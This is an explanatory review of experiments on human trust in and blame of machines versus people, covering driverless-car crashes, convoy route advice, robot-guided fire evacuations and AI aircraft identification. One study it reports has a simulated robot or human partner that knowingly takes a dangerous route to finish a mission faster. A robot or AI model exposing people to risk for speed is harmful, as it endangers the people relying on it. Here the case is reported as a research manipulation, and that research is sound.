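People usually excuse a driver who makes a mistake in a situation that most drivers couldn't handle. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, tested whether people make the same allowance for a machine. In the second of two studies, 317 people each read five stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. All five stories had the same kind of driver (human or machine) and the same kind of situation (simple, novel or complex).

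Complex situations, such as a drunk person jumping in front of the car, demand quick reactions or a lot of information, and may be harder for a human than for a machine. Novel situations call for judgement about something unusual, such as whether to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle, and may be harder for a machine. If people allowed for each driver's weaknesses, they would blame the machine more than the human in complex situations and less in novel ones.

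People assigned less blame in harder situations. For human and machine drivers combined, blame averaged 73 out of 100 per story in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. But people blamed the machine more than the human in both novel and complex situations, including the ones that should have been hardest for it. The results for simple situations were inconclusive. Across all three types of situation, the gap was small, about 0.3 standard deviations. An earlier study with 198 people, which had no novel situations, also found that people blamed the machine more.

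Higher expectations of the machine do not seem to be the reason. Participants rated the same situations as more difficult when a machine was driving, and they thought a mistake was slightly more likely (d = 0.24). They answered after reading about several crashes, which may have lowered their opinion of the machine. People may also hold machines to a higher standard regardless of how well they expect them to perform. Someone may think that a driverless car will struggle with an unusual road layout and conclude that nobody should have put it on that road. Franklin and colleagues had no data to test this explanation.

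### From blame to later trust

Trust depends on what people expect to happen next, so they can lose trust in someone they don't blame for what has already happened. A passenger might not blame a taxi driver at all for having a heart attack at the wheel, but still refuse to ride with him again.

Blame can also rise without any good reason to stop using the machine. Suppose a driverless fleet has had 100 injury crashes in 100 million trips, and human taxi drivers have had 200 in the same number of trips. The fleet then has another injury crash, caused entirely by its software. A passenger may blame the company entirely, but the crash raises the fleet's total by only 1%, and the driverless cars are still about twice as safe as the taxis.

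A self-driving taxi's crash might reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares. One taxi driver falling asleep is little evidence about other taxi drivers, but an error in one car's software could recur in thousands of others. It can therefore be reasonable to lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same failure, even if both deserve equal blame.

The evidence on how blame relates to trust is mixed. Among Franklin and colleagues' participants who read about driverless cars, those who trusted such cars more also blamed them more, although trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame. People who trust a machine may feel more let down when it fails. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* instead found higher trust alongside lower blame. Researchers therefore cannot use blame to measure trust.

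Hidalgo and colleagues' questions about hiring and replacement come closer to measuring reliance. After the failed evacuation, harsher judgement of the algorithm was accompanied by less willingness to hire it. But people who judged a human more harshly for discriminating still didn't want a machine to take over the job. Participants also disapproved more of the cleaner who used the flag than of the robot that did, but they were more inclined to replace the robot with a human than the reverse.

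The participants were all judging imagined events, and their answers had no consequences for them. Someone can give a driverless car 90 points of blame instead of 60 without paying a higher fare, taking a slower journey or awarding anyone damages. Franklin and colleagues argue that the press and social networks could turn a small difference in individual blame into a large difference in public opinion, but their experiments did not test this.

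Experience may also change people's trust in ways that reading about a crash cannot show. In an earlier field experiment by Liu and his colleagues, 300 people rode in a partly automated car, and their trust rose while their negative feelings declined, but the experiment did not measure the effect of a failure. The forecasting experiments measured what people chose after seeing errors, and the maze game measured how much they lent after a partner let them down, but neither tested whether the people who assigned the most blame were the ones who stopped relying on the machine. Testing that would require people to experience the same failure from a human or a machine, say how much each is to blame, and then choose whether to depend on that person or machine again when they have something to lose.

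## Route advice from a person or a machine

If a driver's passenger tells her to go left at a fork and her satellite navigation directs her right, she can't follow both. Researchers have built experiments around this kind of conflict to find out which advice people follow.

Pilots can also receive conflicting instructions from a person and a machine, with lives at stake. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, describe the 2002 collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems on board told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller who, apparently without knowing where the other plane was heading, told him to descend too. One accident cannot show that pilots generally prefer human instructions.

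### Choosing a road for a convoy

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, had forty participants choose routes for a military convoy in a computer task called Convoy Leader. A human aid told them which route to take, while an automated map gave them information that could point to a different one. Each participant faced three scenarios, with low, moderate and high potential for attack along the routes.

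Participants followed the human less in the riskier decisions, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on the human and the map.

These results are weak evidence that danger makes people favour advice from machines. The sample was small, and Pearson and colleagues question whether the human's recommendations were consistent from one scenario to the next. The map may also have given participants a good reason to change their minds. In Pearson and colleagues' version of the task, it marked the sites of earlier roadside bombs and the areas under enemy control. If riskier scenarios had more of these marks along the road the human recommended, participants had better evidence against his advice and might have rejected it even if they trusted him as much as before.

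Pearson and colleagues gave the task to 126 students, who each made a single decision. The map recommended the road with the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different road, based on information he had obtained separately. The students could also choose a third road, which neither recommended. After choosing, they rated their trust in the officer and in the map, how risky the situation seemed and how demanding they found the task.

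Every student faced the same situation. The researchers examined whether students who found it riskier or more demanding trusted the advisers differently, but did not test the effect of changing the risk or workload. Students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, but perceived risk had no significant relationship with trust in the map. Students who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less.

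Both relationships were weak. A student whose risk rating was one standard deviation above average trusted the officer about 0.2 standard deviations more than average, and perceived risk explained only about 4% of the variation in that trust. Students who were more trusting in general trusted both the officer and the map more, and this relationship was much stronger.

Trust might also have affected perceived risk, since a student who found the officer convincing may have concluded that the city was more dangerous. The workload result is even less certain, because students' answers to the different workload questions were not very consistent with each other. One question asked about physical effort, which has little relevance to a task that consists of moving a mouse.

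More students took the officer's road than the map's, but the difference could have been due to chance. An experiment with one decision per person could easily miss a modest preference. Even if all 126 students had taken one of the two recommended roads, a split of 73 to 53 would have been compatible with no preference.

The two experiments measured different things, though their results seem to conflict on whether people favour the machine or the human when danger is greater. Lyons and Stokes changed the danger and recorded what people chose. Pearson and colleagues found that perceived danger was linked to how much people said they trusted the officer, but not significantly to the road they took.

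### What a choice between two advisers measures

When two advisers disagree, a person's choice shows which one she trusts more but, as with the choice of a financial adviser, not by how much. Suppose that exactly one of two roads is safe. A map identifies it 80% of the time and an officer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The map is right and the officer wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and the officer is right and the map wrong in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. When they disagree, the chance that the map is right is

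0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

A commander who knows that the map is right 80% of the time and the officer 70% should follow the map whenever the two disagree. Her choices would look like complete reliance on the machine, although she rates the officer only 10 points lower. In those cases she should also be less than 80% confident in the map, because the officer's disagreement is a sign that the map may be wrong.

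Choices also don't show the effect of anything that raises or lowers trust in both advisers equally. If the map and the officer disagree, the commander has an even chance of being right whichever one he follows, whether each adviser is right 90% of the time or 60%. In the convoy experiment, the more trusting students rated both advisers higher, which their choice of road might not have shown.

Rating each adviser separately avoids this problem, but the scales may differ. Pearson and colleagues measured trust in the officer with a scale designed for people and trust in the map with a shorter scale designed for machines. Participants rated their confidence in the human's skills on the first and their wariness of the system on the second, so subtracting one score from the other would not give a meaningful trust gap. *In Automation We Trust?*, a second analysis of the same students by Pearson,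 Welk and Mayhorn, found that those who saw more risk rated the officer higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. It had no matching ratings of the map, and benevolence is hard to define for a map.

The third road, which neither adviser recommended, let people reject both. *Leading the Convoy* compared the 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers were significantly more likely to take the third road, but the shares following the map and the officer did not differ significantly between the two groups. If the task had offered only the two recommended roads, some soldiers who trusted neither adviser would have counted as relying on one of them. The national security professionals in the forecasting experiments by Logg and colleagues also gave little weight to advice from either source.

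### Advisers with different expertise

The officer in the video may have seemed better informed than the map. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, tested the effect of apparent expertise in a similar convoy task by varying the descriptions of both advisers. People tended to trust the human more, and trusted the machine more only when it was described as having far greater expertise. Trust ratings also predicted well which adviser people followed.

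This is the best evidence from the convoy task of a trust gap in favour of the human. But it isn't a comparison at the same risk, because participants would need to know how often each adviser had sent convoys into an attack. A human expert may also know things that a map cannot show. If a local informant has just told the officer about an ambush, it is sensible to follow the officer's advice even if the map has the better record.

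The pattern was different for luggage screening in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability*, where people relied more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" human. When "expert" advisers made errors, reliance on the machine fell significantly relative to reliance on the human. People may have expected even a basic machine to be good at spotting objects in a scan, but not at using a map in a war zone.

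Trust does not always predict whose advice people take. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Many ignored both, but among those who did take advice, people who liked the machine more than the human shifted towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to reliance.

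People who travel the same roads every week can learn from results as well as from descriptions. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants and real incentives. In one, experienced participants recommended the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average.

Judging advisers only by which one usually does better could be dangerous when choosing a route. Suppose an officer's roads are 10 minutes faster than a map's on 95 trips out of 100, but an attack on each of the other five delays the convoy by 300 minutes. The officer's advice saves 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 minutes per trip and loses 0.05 × 300 = 15, so it is worse by 5.5 minutes on average. A commander who judges this way will still choose the officer. She would choose the map for the same reason if their records were swapped.

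### The shortest route and harder tasks

People seem readier to trust a machine when they want the shortest route rather than the safest. The University of Georgia's *Works well with robots?* describes US Army-funded research by Aaron Schecter in which participants did a planning task, such as drawing the shortest route between two points on a map. They were more likely to trust advice from an algorithm than from another human.

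The difference from the convoy experiments makes sense if people are judging competence. Most people know that computers are good at calculating the shortest route. But the safest road through a hostile city depends on what the enemy will do next, which can be only partly predicted from past bomb sites.

Schecter's team also found that people favour algorithms more as a task gets harder, in experiments with photographs of crowds instead of maps. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked 1,500 people across three experiments to estimate how many people were in each photograph. Participants could change their estimates after seeing advice attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 pictures or to the average guess of 5,000 people. The advice was the same under both labels.

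In the first experiment, the weight of advice was about 0.11 higher for the algorithm on easy photographs and 0.14 higher on hard ones. In all three experiments, this difference was just under 0.04 larger on hard photographs than on easy ones. For someone whose first guess is 100 people below the advice, that increase would mean moving about four people closer to it.

Difficulty mainly makes people rely more on advice, whether it comes from people or an algorithm. In the first experiment, harder photographs increased the weight people gave to the crowd's advice by about 0.13 and to the algorithm's by about 0.17.

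In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (just over 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). People also reacted more harshly to machine error in the forecasting experiments, but the difference here was small, and people still gave the algorithm more weight overall.

In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, people changed their answers after 31% of the advice from an algorithm and 18% of the advice from other people. Schecter suggests that people trust computers more when a task is analytical, but that can't be the only reason, because word association is hardly analytical. Schecter, Bogert and Lauharatanahirun (2023), in *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion?*, also found a general preference for algorithmic advice in three experiments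 with 451 people. The preference varied with how well people tolerated uncertainty, and in some circumstances it turned into aversion.

### A partner who leads the way into danger

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent participants on a simulated military mission with a partner that was either a virtual human or a robot. The partner led the way and warned of danger, but at one point the two ran into a hazard that the partner had not warned about.

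The partner then gave one of two explanations. In the error version, it said it had failed to detect the threat. In the choice version, it said it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity several times during the task, so the researchers could see which ratings recovered after the explanation.

All three ratings recovered after the partner admitted an error, but only the ability ratings recovered after it said that it had chosen the risk. This is reasonable, because a partner that knew about the danger has shown that it can detect threats, but also that it will expose others to them to save time. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot, and the same was true for the three kinds of failure in the maze game by Alarcon and colleagues.

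The two explanations give people different reasons to worry about the next trip. Better sensors or more practice might help a partner that misses one threat in 20, but better detection won't help if the partner already detects every threat and still takes the dangerous road whenever that saves ten minutes. Followers who would accept that risk to save time may not object, but those who wouldn't should find another partner, whether human or machine.

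The experiment closely matched the human and robot partners' failures and explanations, but the human partner was a character on a screen. Participants may have seen both partners as parts of the same computer program, which would make their ratings similar even if they would treat a real soldier and a real robot differently. The ratings also measured how trustworthy each partner seemed, and people who rate two partners equally may not be equally willing to follow them.

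### Combining advice with one's own view

Drivers often have their own opinion about which route to take. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, examined how people combine their own judgement with a recommendation. The 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate and then learned the true answer. Each person completed more than 100 rounds, so the researchers could identify individual strategies instead of relying on a group average.

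They compared three rules for how far people move towards advice. Under simple averaging, a person always moves the same fraction of the way. Under "agent doubt", she moves a smaller fraction when the advice is far from her own estimate, because the advice seems implausible. Under "self-doubt", she moves a larger fraction in that case, because she suspects she has made a mistake.

Suppose a driver expects a journey to take 40 minutes, her navigation device predicts 60, and she settles on 50. If the device had predicted 80 minutes, simple averaging would take her to 60. In the versions of the other rules that Love and colleagues tested, movement grows with the square root of the distance under agent doubt and with its square under self-doubt. Doubling the distance would multiply her movement of 10 minutes by √2 or by 4:

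agent doubt: 40 + 10 × √2 ≈ 54 minutes

self-doubt: 40 + 10 × 4 = 80 minutes

Averaging described more participants than either alternative. It best described 36 of the 89 people both before and after a period of less accurate recommendations, and 77 in at least one of those two phases. Four participants followed the self-doubt rule in both phases, and none followed the agent-doubt rule in both.

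People gave the recommendations an average weight of 0.57 when the advice was accurate. The weight fell to 0.32 when the advice got worse and recovered only to 0.46 when it became accurate again. People could have done better by trusting the recommendations more. In the first phase, their final estimates were off by an average of 1.58 percentage points, while the recommendations were off by 0.75.

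Love and colleagues did not tell participants where the recommendations came from, although online participants probably assumed that a computer generated them. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people use the same rule for human and machine advisers. But some of the reasons people stick to their own estimates apply to any adviser. For example, Bogert (2021) mentions in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* that people remain attached to a number they have already given. If people average their own estimates with advice from both humans and machines, a trust gap would appear as a difference in how far they move toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between it and their own estimate.

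A driver who thinks the north bridge is quickest, but whose device recommends the south bridge, has to choose one of them, so a small difference in trust can decide her route. If she were estimating her journey time, she could average her own guess with the device's, and the same difference in trust would shift her estimate by only a minute or two.

### Satellite navigation and delivery routes

Satellite navigation is the most familiar form of route advice from a machine. The British road-safety organisation PACTS (2023) mentions concerns that drivers who rely on it for years may become worse at reading maps and finding their own way. This would not show that drivers trust a machine more than a person, because someone whose spouse always gives the directions may not learn the roads either.

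*Human Machine Last Mile Deliveries* (2025) explains that delivery companies use algorithms to recommend routes to couriers that keep down distance, time or fuel. Many solve a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest trip that visits every stop. A courier who departs from the recommended route may know that a street floods or that a customer is out until noon. She prefers her own judgement to the algorithm's on that trip, but she might depart just as readily from a route planned by a colleague.

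A delivery company could test whether couriers trust software and people differently by telling some couriers that their route came from the software and others that it came from a dispatcher. If a dispatcher had checked and approved every route, neither description would be a lie. The company could then compare how often the two groups left the recommended route, and whether that changed after a route led them into a traffic jam.

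## Following a robot out of a burning building

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot's directions in an emergency. The experiment, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), has become a standard example of people trusting a machine too much. Every participant had a robot guide, so the experiment did not compare trust in robots with trust in humans, as the Christian Science Monitor's headline *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* implies.

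### A staged fire in an office building

The participants, mostly college-aged, thought they had come to read an article and answer questions about it. The researchers told them that a robot would guide them to a conference room and that the experiment would also test how well it did this. The robot was a customised Pioneer P3-AT, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). It had arms for pointing and an unlit sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot", and a researcher controlled it by hand.

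In the main experiment, the robot led 13 people straight to the room. It led another 13 there after circling inside a nearby room on the way. While each participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The participant opened the door and found the robot in the smoke, with its sign lit and its arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The entrance the participant had used was close by and clearly marked with exit signs.

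All 26 people followed the robot's directions, including the 13 who had just seen it go in circles. Engadget reports that 30 people started the experiment. The researchers removed two of them, and two others never left the room. If the two who stayed in the room count as not following the robot, the share who followed it falls from 100% to 93%.

The team then tried worse failures on 16 more people. Five had a robot that broke down, five had one that could no longer move, and six had one that pointed during the alarm to a dark room with no visible exit. When the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, a researcher told the participant that it had broken down. The group sizes come from slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers (*Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*).

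In a later article, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report that 27 of the 29 people who had a faulty robot followed it or stood by it. Since all 13 people led in circles followed the robot, 14 of the 16 in the smaller groups must have followed it or stood by it. Standing beside a robot in a smoky corridor isn't the same as following it, although it could be just as dangerous in a real fire. They found that people stopped following only when the robot made errors during the emergency itself, and some followed even then.

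These groups are too small to show that earlier mistakes make no difference. If the robot's going in circles had lowered each person's chance of following to 80%, all 13 would still have followed about one time in 18. The experiment does rule out the collapse in reliance that the researchers had expected.

Following the robot to the back exit could have been reasonable. Smoke in the hallway was a reason to doubt the familiar way out, and an emergency robot might have information about where the fire was. A participant who thought the front door was 70% likely to be safe and the robot's exit 80% likely, even after the detour, should follow the robot. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people could see that it had no exit, yet most of the six did not leave the way they had come in. But six people are very few to support a general claim about robots.

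### Virtual robots that lost followers after one mistake

The researchers expected people to abandon the robot because participants in online experiments had done so. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 106 people for one experiment and 129 for another. Participants used their keyboards to find the exit from a virtual maze that looked like an office. They did this twice, choosing before each attempt whether to use a robot guide.

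A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. One kind of bad robot took 90 seconds, and another went to a corner with no exit and stopped. Self-reported trust was 53% lower after bad guidance. People who said they trusted the robot usually chose to use it, with a correlation of 0.745 between the two answers.

In one version of the maze, participants could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly. In the other, the researchers told them that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Wagner and colleagues report that after the robot failed once, use of it fell by 30% in the bonus version and by 50% in the survival version. Some people in the bonus version said they no longer trusted the robot but used it again because they thought it was better than having no guide, so their choices alone would overstate their trust.

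The team also built a virtual office, where it ran the same events that it later staged with smoke. A robot guided each of 114 people to a meeting room, an emergency began, and the robot offered to lead the way out. People trusted the robot much less, and were much less likely to follow it, when it had taken a roundabout route to the room.

A well-timed message could persuade some people to trust the robot again. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies and promises on 319 people in the virtual office. The messages worked when participants received them as they chose an exit, but not straight after the robot's mistake. In the smoke-filled building, nearly everyone followed the robot even though it had not apologized.

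People in the building were more willing than people in the maze to follow a robot that had failed. This is odd because they had just come in and so knew a way out, whereas people in the maze had never seen the exit and had some reason to keep using a poor guide.

### What changed between the screen and the building

One possible reason is that the robot was physically present in the building. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when a robot on a video screen did. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes a later experiment with a physically present robot. Researchers set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 people, and about 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

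Physical presence can't be enough by itself, though. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) mentions another team's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. Wagner's group separately tested whether a robot's gestures are easier to understand in person, and found that people understood the directions about equally well from a simulation, a video and a robot in the room.

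Time pressure is a weaker explanation, because people in the survival version of the maze had only 30 seconds to get out and still turned against the robot. Real smoke and a real alarm may narrow people's attention in a way that a countdown does not. In the building, many participants did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Some may not have realised they had a choice, in which case following the robot is weak evidence that they trusted it more than the sign.

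Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that danger increases overtrust, perhaps because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility. But in the maze study, people were about 15% less likely to choose the robot for the first round when the researchers described the task as a matter of survival than when they said a bonus was at stake. That danger was only imagined, though, and real fear might not make people more careful.

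Participants may also have doubted that the fire was real. They gave the emergency low ratings for realism, and several put the smoke down to the experiment. Wagner and colleagues' own model of trust shows why this matters. It treats the risk of following a robot as

risk = loss if the robot is wrong × probability that it is wrong

Someone who believes the fire is real takes a terrible risk if she follows a robot that she thinks has a 10% chance of leading her into the flames. If she is sure the fire is staged, she risks at most a wasted minute, so she might follow the robot out of curiosity even if she thinks it is 90% likely to be wrong.

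Disbelief cannot fully explain why people followed the robot either, since people at their computers knew they were in no danger and still stopped using it. But they had a reason to want the best route, because it could win them the game or the bonus, and they could refuse the robot with a click. In the building, people who doubted the fire had nothing to gain from finding the best exit. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have followed the robot to be polite or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study.

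Trust in the researchers could have had the same effect. They had introduced the robot and told people to follow it at the start, and participants could reasonably assume that a university would not let it lead them into danger. Afterwards, 81% agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred their trust from having followed it, so this answer does not separate trust in the robot from trust in the researchers.

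The move from the screen to the building changed all of these conditions at once, so the experiments cannot show which mattered. The most plausible explanation is that several did, and that people who only half believed in the fire and saw an official-looking robot telling them where to go had little reason to defy it.

### Would people have followed a human guide?

After reading about the experiment, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) how the robot would compare as an authority figure with someone in protective clothing, someone dressed for the office or a visibly panicking student.

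The 2016 experiment cannot show whether people trust a robot and a human guide differently, and adding a human guide to the same design would not have helped much. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so a human guide could at best have matched it. The trust gap (human minus machine) could only have been zero or negative, even if people had much more confidence in the human. Small groups would also have made the comparison harder. If 13 people had met a human guide who also went in circles, and nine had followed him, the gap would have been minus 31 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

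In evacuations without a robot, people often stay where they are when an alarm sounds, and they sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for a familiar entrance, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute involved in the experiment. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, rescuers found people still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Left alone in the smoke, most participants in the experiment would probably have waited or gone back the way they came, so the robot seems to have changed what they did.

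Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, note that crowds tend to head for the same exit, which can cause deadly crushes, and that evacuees may be more likely to follow other people than a robot. The closest thing to a test of this is a virtual experiment that Wagner describes. A robot guided people to a meeting room, with or without mistakes. When an emergency began, the robot directed them to an exit on the right, and some of them also saw a crowd running to the left.

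In one version, the robot went ahead of the participant all the way to the exit. In the other, each robot stayed in place and directed people to the next one. The share who followed was:

| Earlier mistake | Crowd running the other way | Robot leads the way | Robots point the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75% | 27% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 19% |
| No | Yes | 45% | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | Under 12% | 3% |

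When the robot led the way, a crowd running in the opposite direction lowered the rate of following by 30 points. An earlier mistake by the robot lowered it by 15 points when participants saw nobody else and by at least 33 when they saw people running the other way. People may put up with a poor guide until they see an alternative. If so, fewer participants in the smoke-filled building might have followed the robot had they seen other people leaving by the front door.

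This still doesn't compare a robot with a person who has the same record. A crowd moving left is evidence that several people think there is a way out there, so one person running left might have had far less influence. The crowd had also made no mistakes that participants knew of, whereas half of the robots had. And some of the people who ignored the robot may not have followed the crowd.

The number of people who would have followed a human guide in the 2016 experiment depends heavily on who the guide was. During the 2003 fire that killed 100 people at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, evacuees followed directions from staff, police officers and firefighters. A steward in a high-visibility jacket would probably have persuaded nearly everyone to use the back exit, so people would have trusted the human and the robot about equally. A fellow student who had just got lost on the way to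 the meeting room might have persuaded far fewer, in which case people would have trusted the robot more. Both estimates are guesses. They differ because one guide would seem more competent than the other, so a fair test would have to give the human the same sign and official role as the robot.

It is also hard to guess how much trust the steward would have lost after a mistake. In the 2015 forecasting experiments, people lost more confidence in a model than in a person after seeing both make errors. In the maze game by Alarcon and colleagues, the effect of a failure did not depend on whether the partner was a human or a robot. People can keep obeying a human authority despite bad directions. Wagner recalls that during the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, loudspeaker announcements told people to return to their desks.

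The same uncertainty applies to another well-known demonstration, in which Booth and colleagues sent a robot to the locked door of a student dormitory. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals let it in about 80% of the time when it appeared to be delivering food. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. The students did not know they were in an experiment, so they were not opening the door to please the researchers. But students also hold doors open for human couriers, and the figures do not show whether they would have let in a stranger carrying food more or less often than the robot.

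In the staged fire, people complied with a robot, and at least in the dark-room condition, some of them probably trusted it too much. The experiment gives no reason to think they would have trusted a person less.

### Making a fair test possible

A direct test would have a robot guide some people and a human steward guide others, with the same sign, the same gestures and the same earlier detour. A third group would have no guide, to show how many people use the back exit anyway. If 75% followed one guide and 60% the other, the researchers would need about 150 people per guide to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing that many would be hard because the fake fire has to surprise them. Wagner points out that word spreads quickly on a campus, so such experiments have to finish within a few days and nights.

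Virtual reality could make larger experiments practical. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Participants wear a headset and slide their feet to walk through a university building. They first practise wandering off on their own and learn that they can use any exit, so that they don't follow the robot merely because they think the game requires it. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a gunman attacks. The robot recommends hiding and later tries to lead the participant towards a distant exit near the gunman, although other people have fled to safety through closer ones.

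In the comparison condition, the robot announces that it is powering down and gives no advice. This shows how much the robot's advice changes what people do, but not whether the same advice from a person would change it more. A third condition with a human character in place of the robot would be technically easy to add, but participants might still see both as parts of the same program, as they may have in the military simulation by Kox and colleagues.

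*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) proposes that robots keep out of the way of people trying to escape, rather than lead evacuations. It cites legal and ethical concerns as well as overtrust, the danger that people will follow a faulty robot. The overtrust argument does not depend on whether people trust robots more than humans, since a faulty robot with many followers is dangerous either way. But the alternative may be a human guide, and if people would follow a mistaken steward just as readily, the better choice is whichever guide makes fewer mistakes.

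Wagner recommends giving evacuation robots lights, forceful gestures and an authoritative manner, because a robot cannot save people who ignore it. The same features would help a broken robot lead people the wrong way, so he also recommends showing that a robot will do no harm before anyone installs it.

Away from emergencies, people follow guide robots much less passively. Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues (2026) found that being guided by a robot takes continual coordination, starting with how someone begins to follow. *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which blind and partially sighted museum visitors kept deciding when to follow a robot and when to act on their own. A museum visitor can try the robot's suggestion, abandon it and return to it a minute later, whereas the people in the smoke made one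 decision, with an alarm sounding and no chance to see where the robot's exit led.

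## Identifying aircraft with advice from an analyst or an algorithm

An experiment on identifying military aircraft gave people the same advice from a human and from an AI, whereas nobody in the staged fire had a human guide. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked roughly 9,000 adults whether each aircraft in a series belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. In a war, mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy could lead a crew to shoot down its own side's pilots, and mistaking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one could let an attacker through. Participants only had to label the aircraft, not decide whether to fire.

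The survey ran in 2022 with about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's whole adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented adults in cities. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

### One round of the task

Participants first learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practise on five pictures with no time limit and find out after each whether they were right. They then complete ten rounds with only 10 or 7 seconds for each, and with some of the features partly or completely hidden. The last five rounds are harder than the first five.

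Suppose a participant decides that an aircraft is friendly. She then reads that a human analyst, who "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", has identified it as an enemy. She is reminded of her first answer and asked for a final one. In another round, the adviser might be an AI algorithm described the same way. Some analysts and some algorithms are instead described as "still undergoing testing and being trained". About one round in nine is a control, in which she is told that her team could not reach her, and her first answer stands.

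The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so human and AI advisers were equally accurate, and the extensively tested ones were no better than those still in testing. Participants did not know this, and the descriptions gave no error rates, so participants could still infer different risks from identical wording.

If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design implies, the adviser contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds, however skilled the participant was. For someone whose first answers are right 70% of the time, the chance of a contradiction is

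0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5

A participant who always sided with the adviser would then switch in 50% of rounds. Participants actually switched in 23%, so they accepted a little under half of the advice that contradicted them, assuming they rarely switched when the adviser agreed.

Most participants had little reason to be so confident. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, when guessing would have given them 50%. The advice was no better than guessing, but participants who believed the descriptions could have expected a trained adviser to do better than they did. They were reluctant to take advice from humans as well as from the AI.

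### Extensively tested advisers and advisers still in testing

People switched their answers more often for the human than for the AI when the advisers had extensive testing behind them, but more often for the AI when the advisers were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people have the most confidence in a fully trained human, but may expect even an unfinished AI to make fewer mistakes than a human who is still learning.

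Such a crossover can occur without any preference for humans or machines. A participant might believe that a trained analyst is right 90% of the time and a tested AI 88%, while a trainee is right 65% of the time and an unfinished AI 70%. If she relies more on the adviser she thinks is more accurate, she will favour the trained analyst over the tested AI, but the unfinished AI over the trainee.

The crossover was also small. People switched in about 24% of rounds with an extensively tested human, the highest of the four rates, and the average was 23%. Horowitz and Kahn's regressions, which estimate the effect of each factor while holding others constant, also support this. Extensive testing raised switching by 1.6 percentage points for human advice and 1.7 for AI advice, whereas a crossover can occur only if the description makes more difference for human advisers than for AI ones. Given the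 margins of error, the human's lead among tested advisers and the AI's lead among untested ones are unlikely to total much more than one percentage point.

Another regression seems to show a much clearer preference for AI, with AI advice raising switching by 4.5 points. This is probably an artefact of the control rounds. The regression covers 90,160 rounds, but participants could switch in only 80,158. It seems to count the other 10,002 as rounds in which people kept their answer, and to include them in the comparison group for AI advice.

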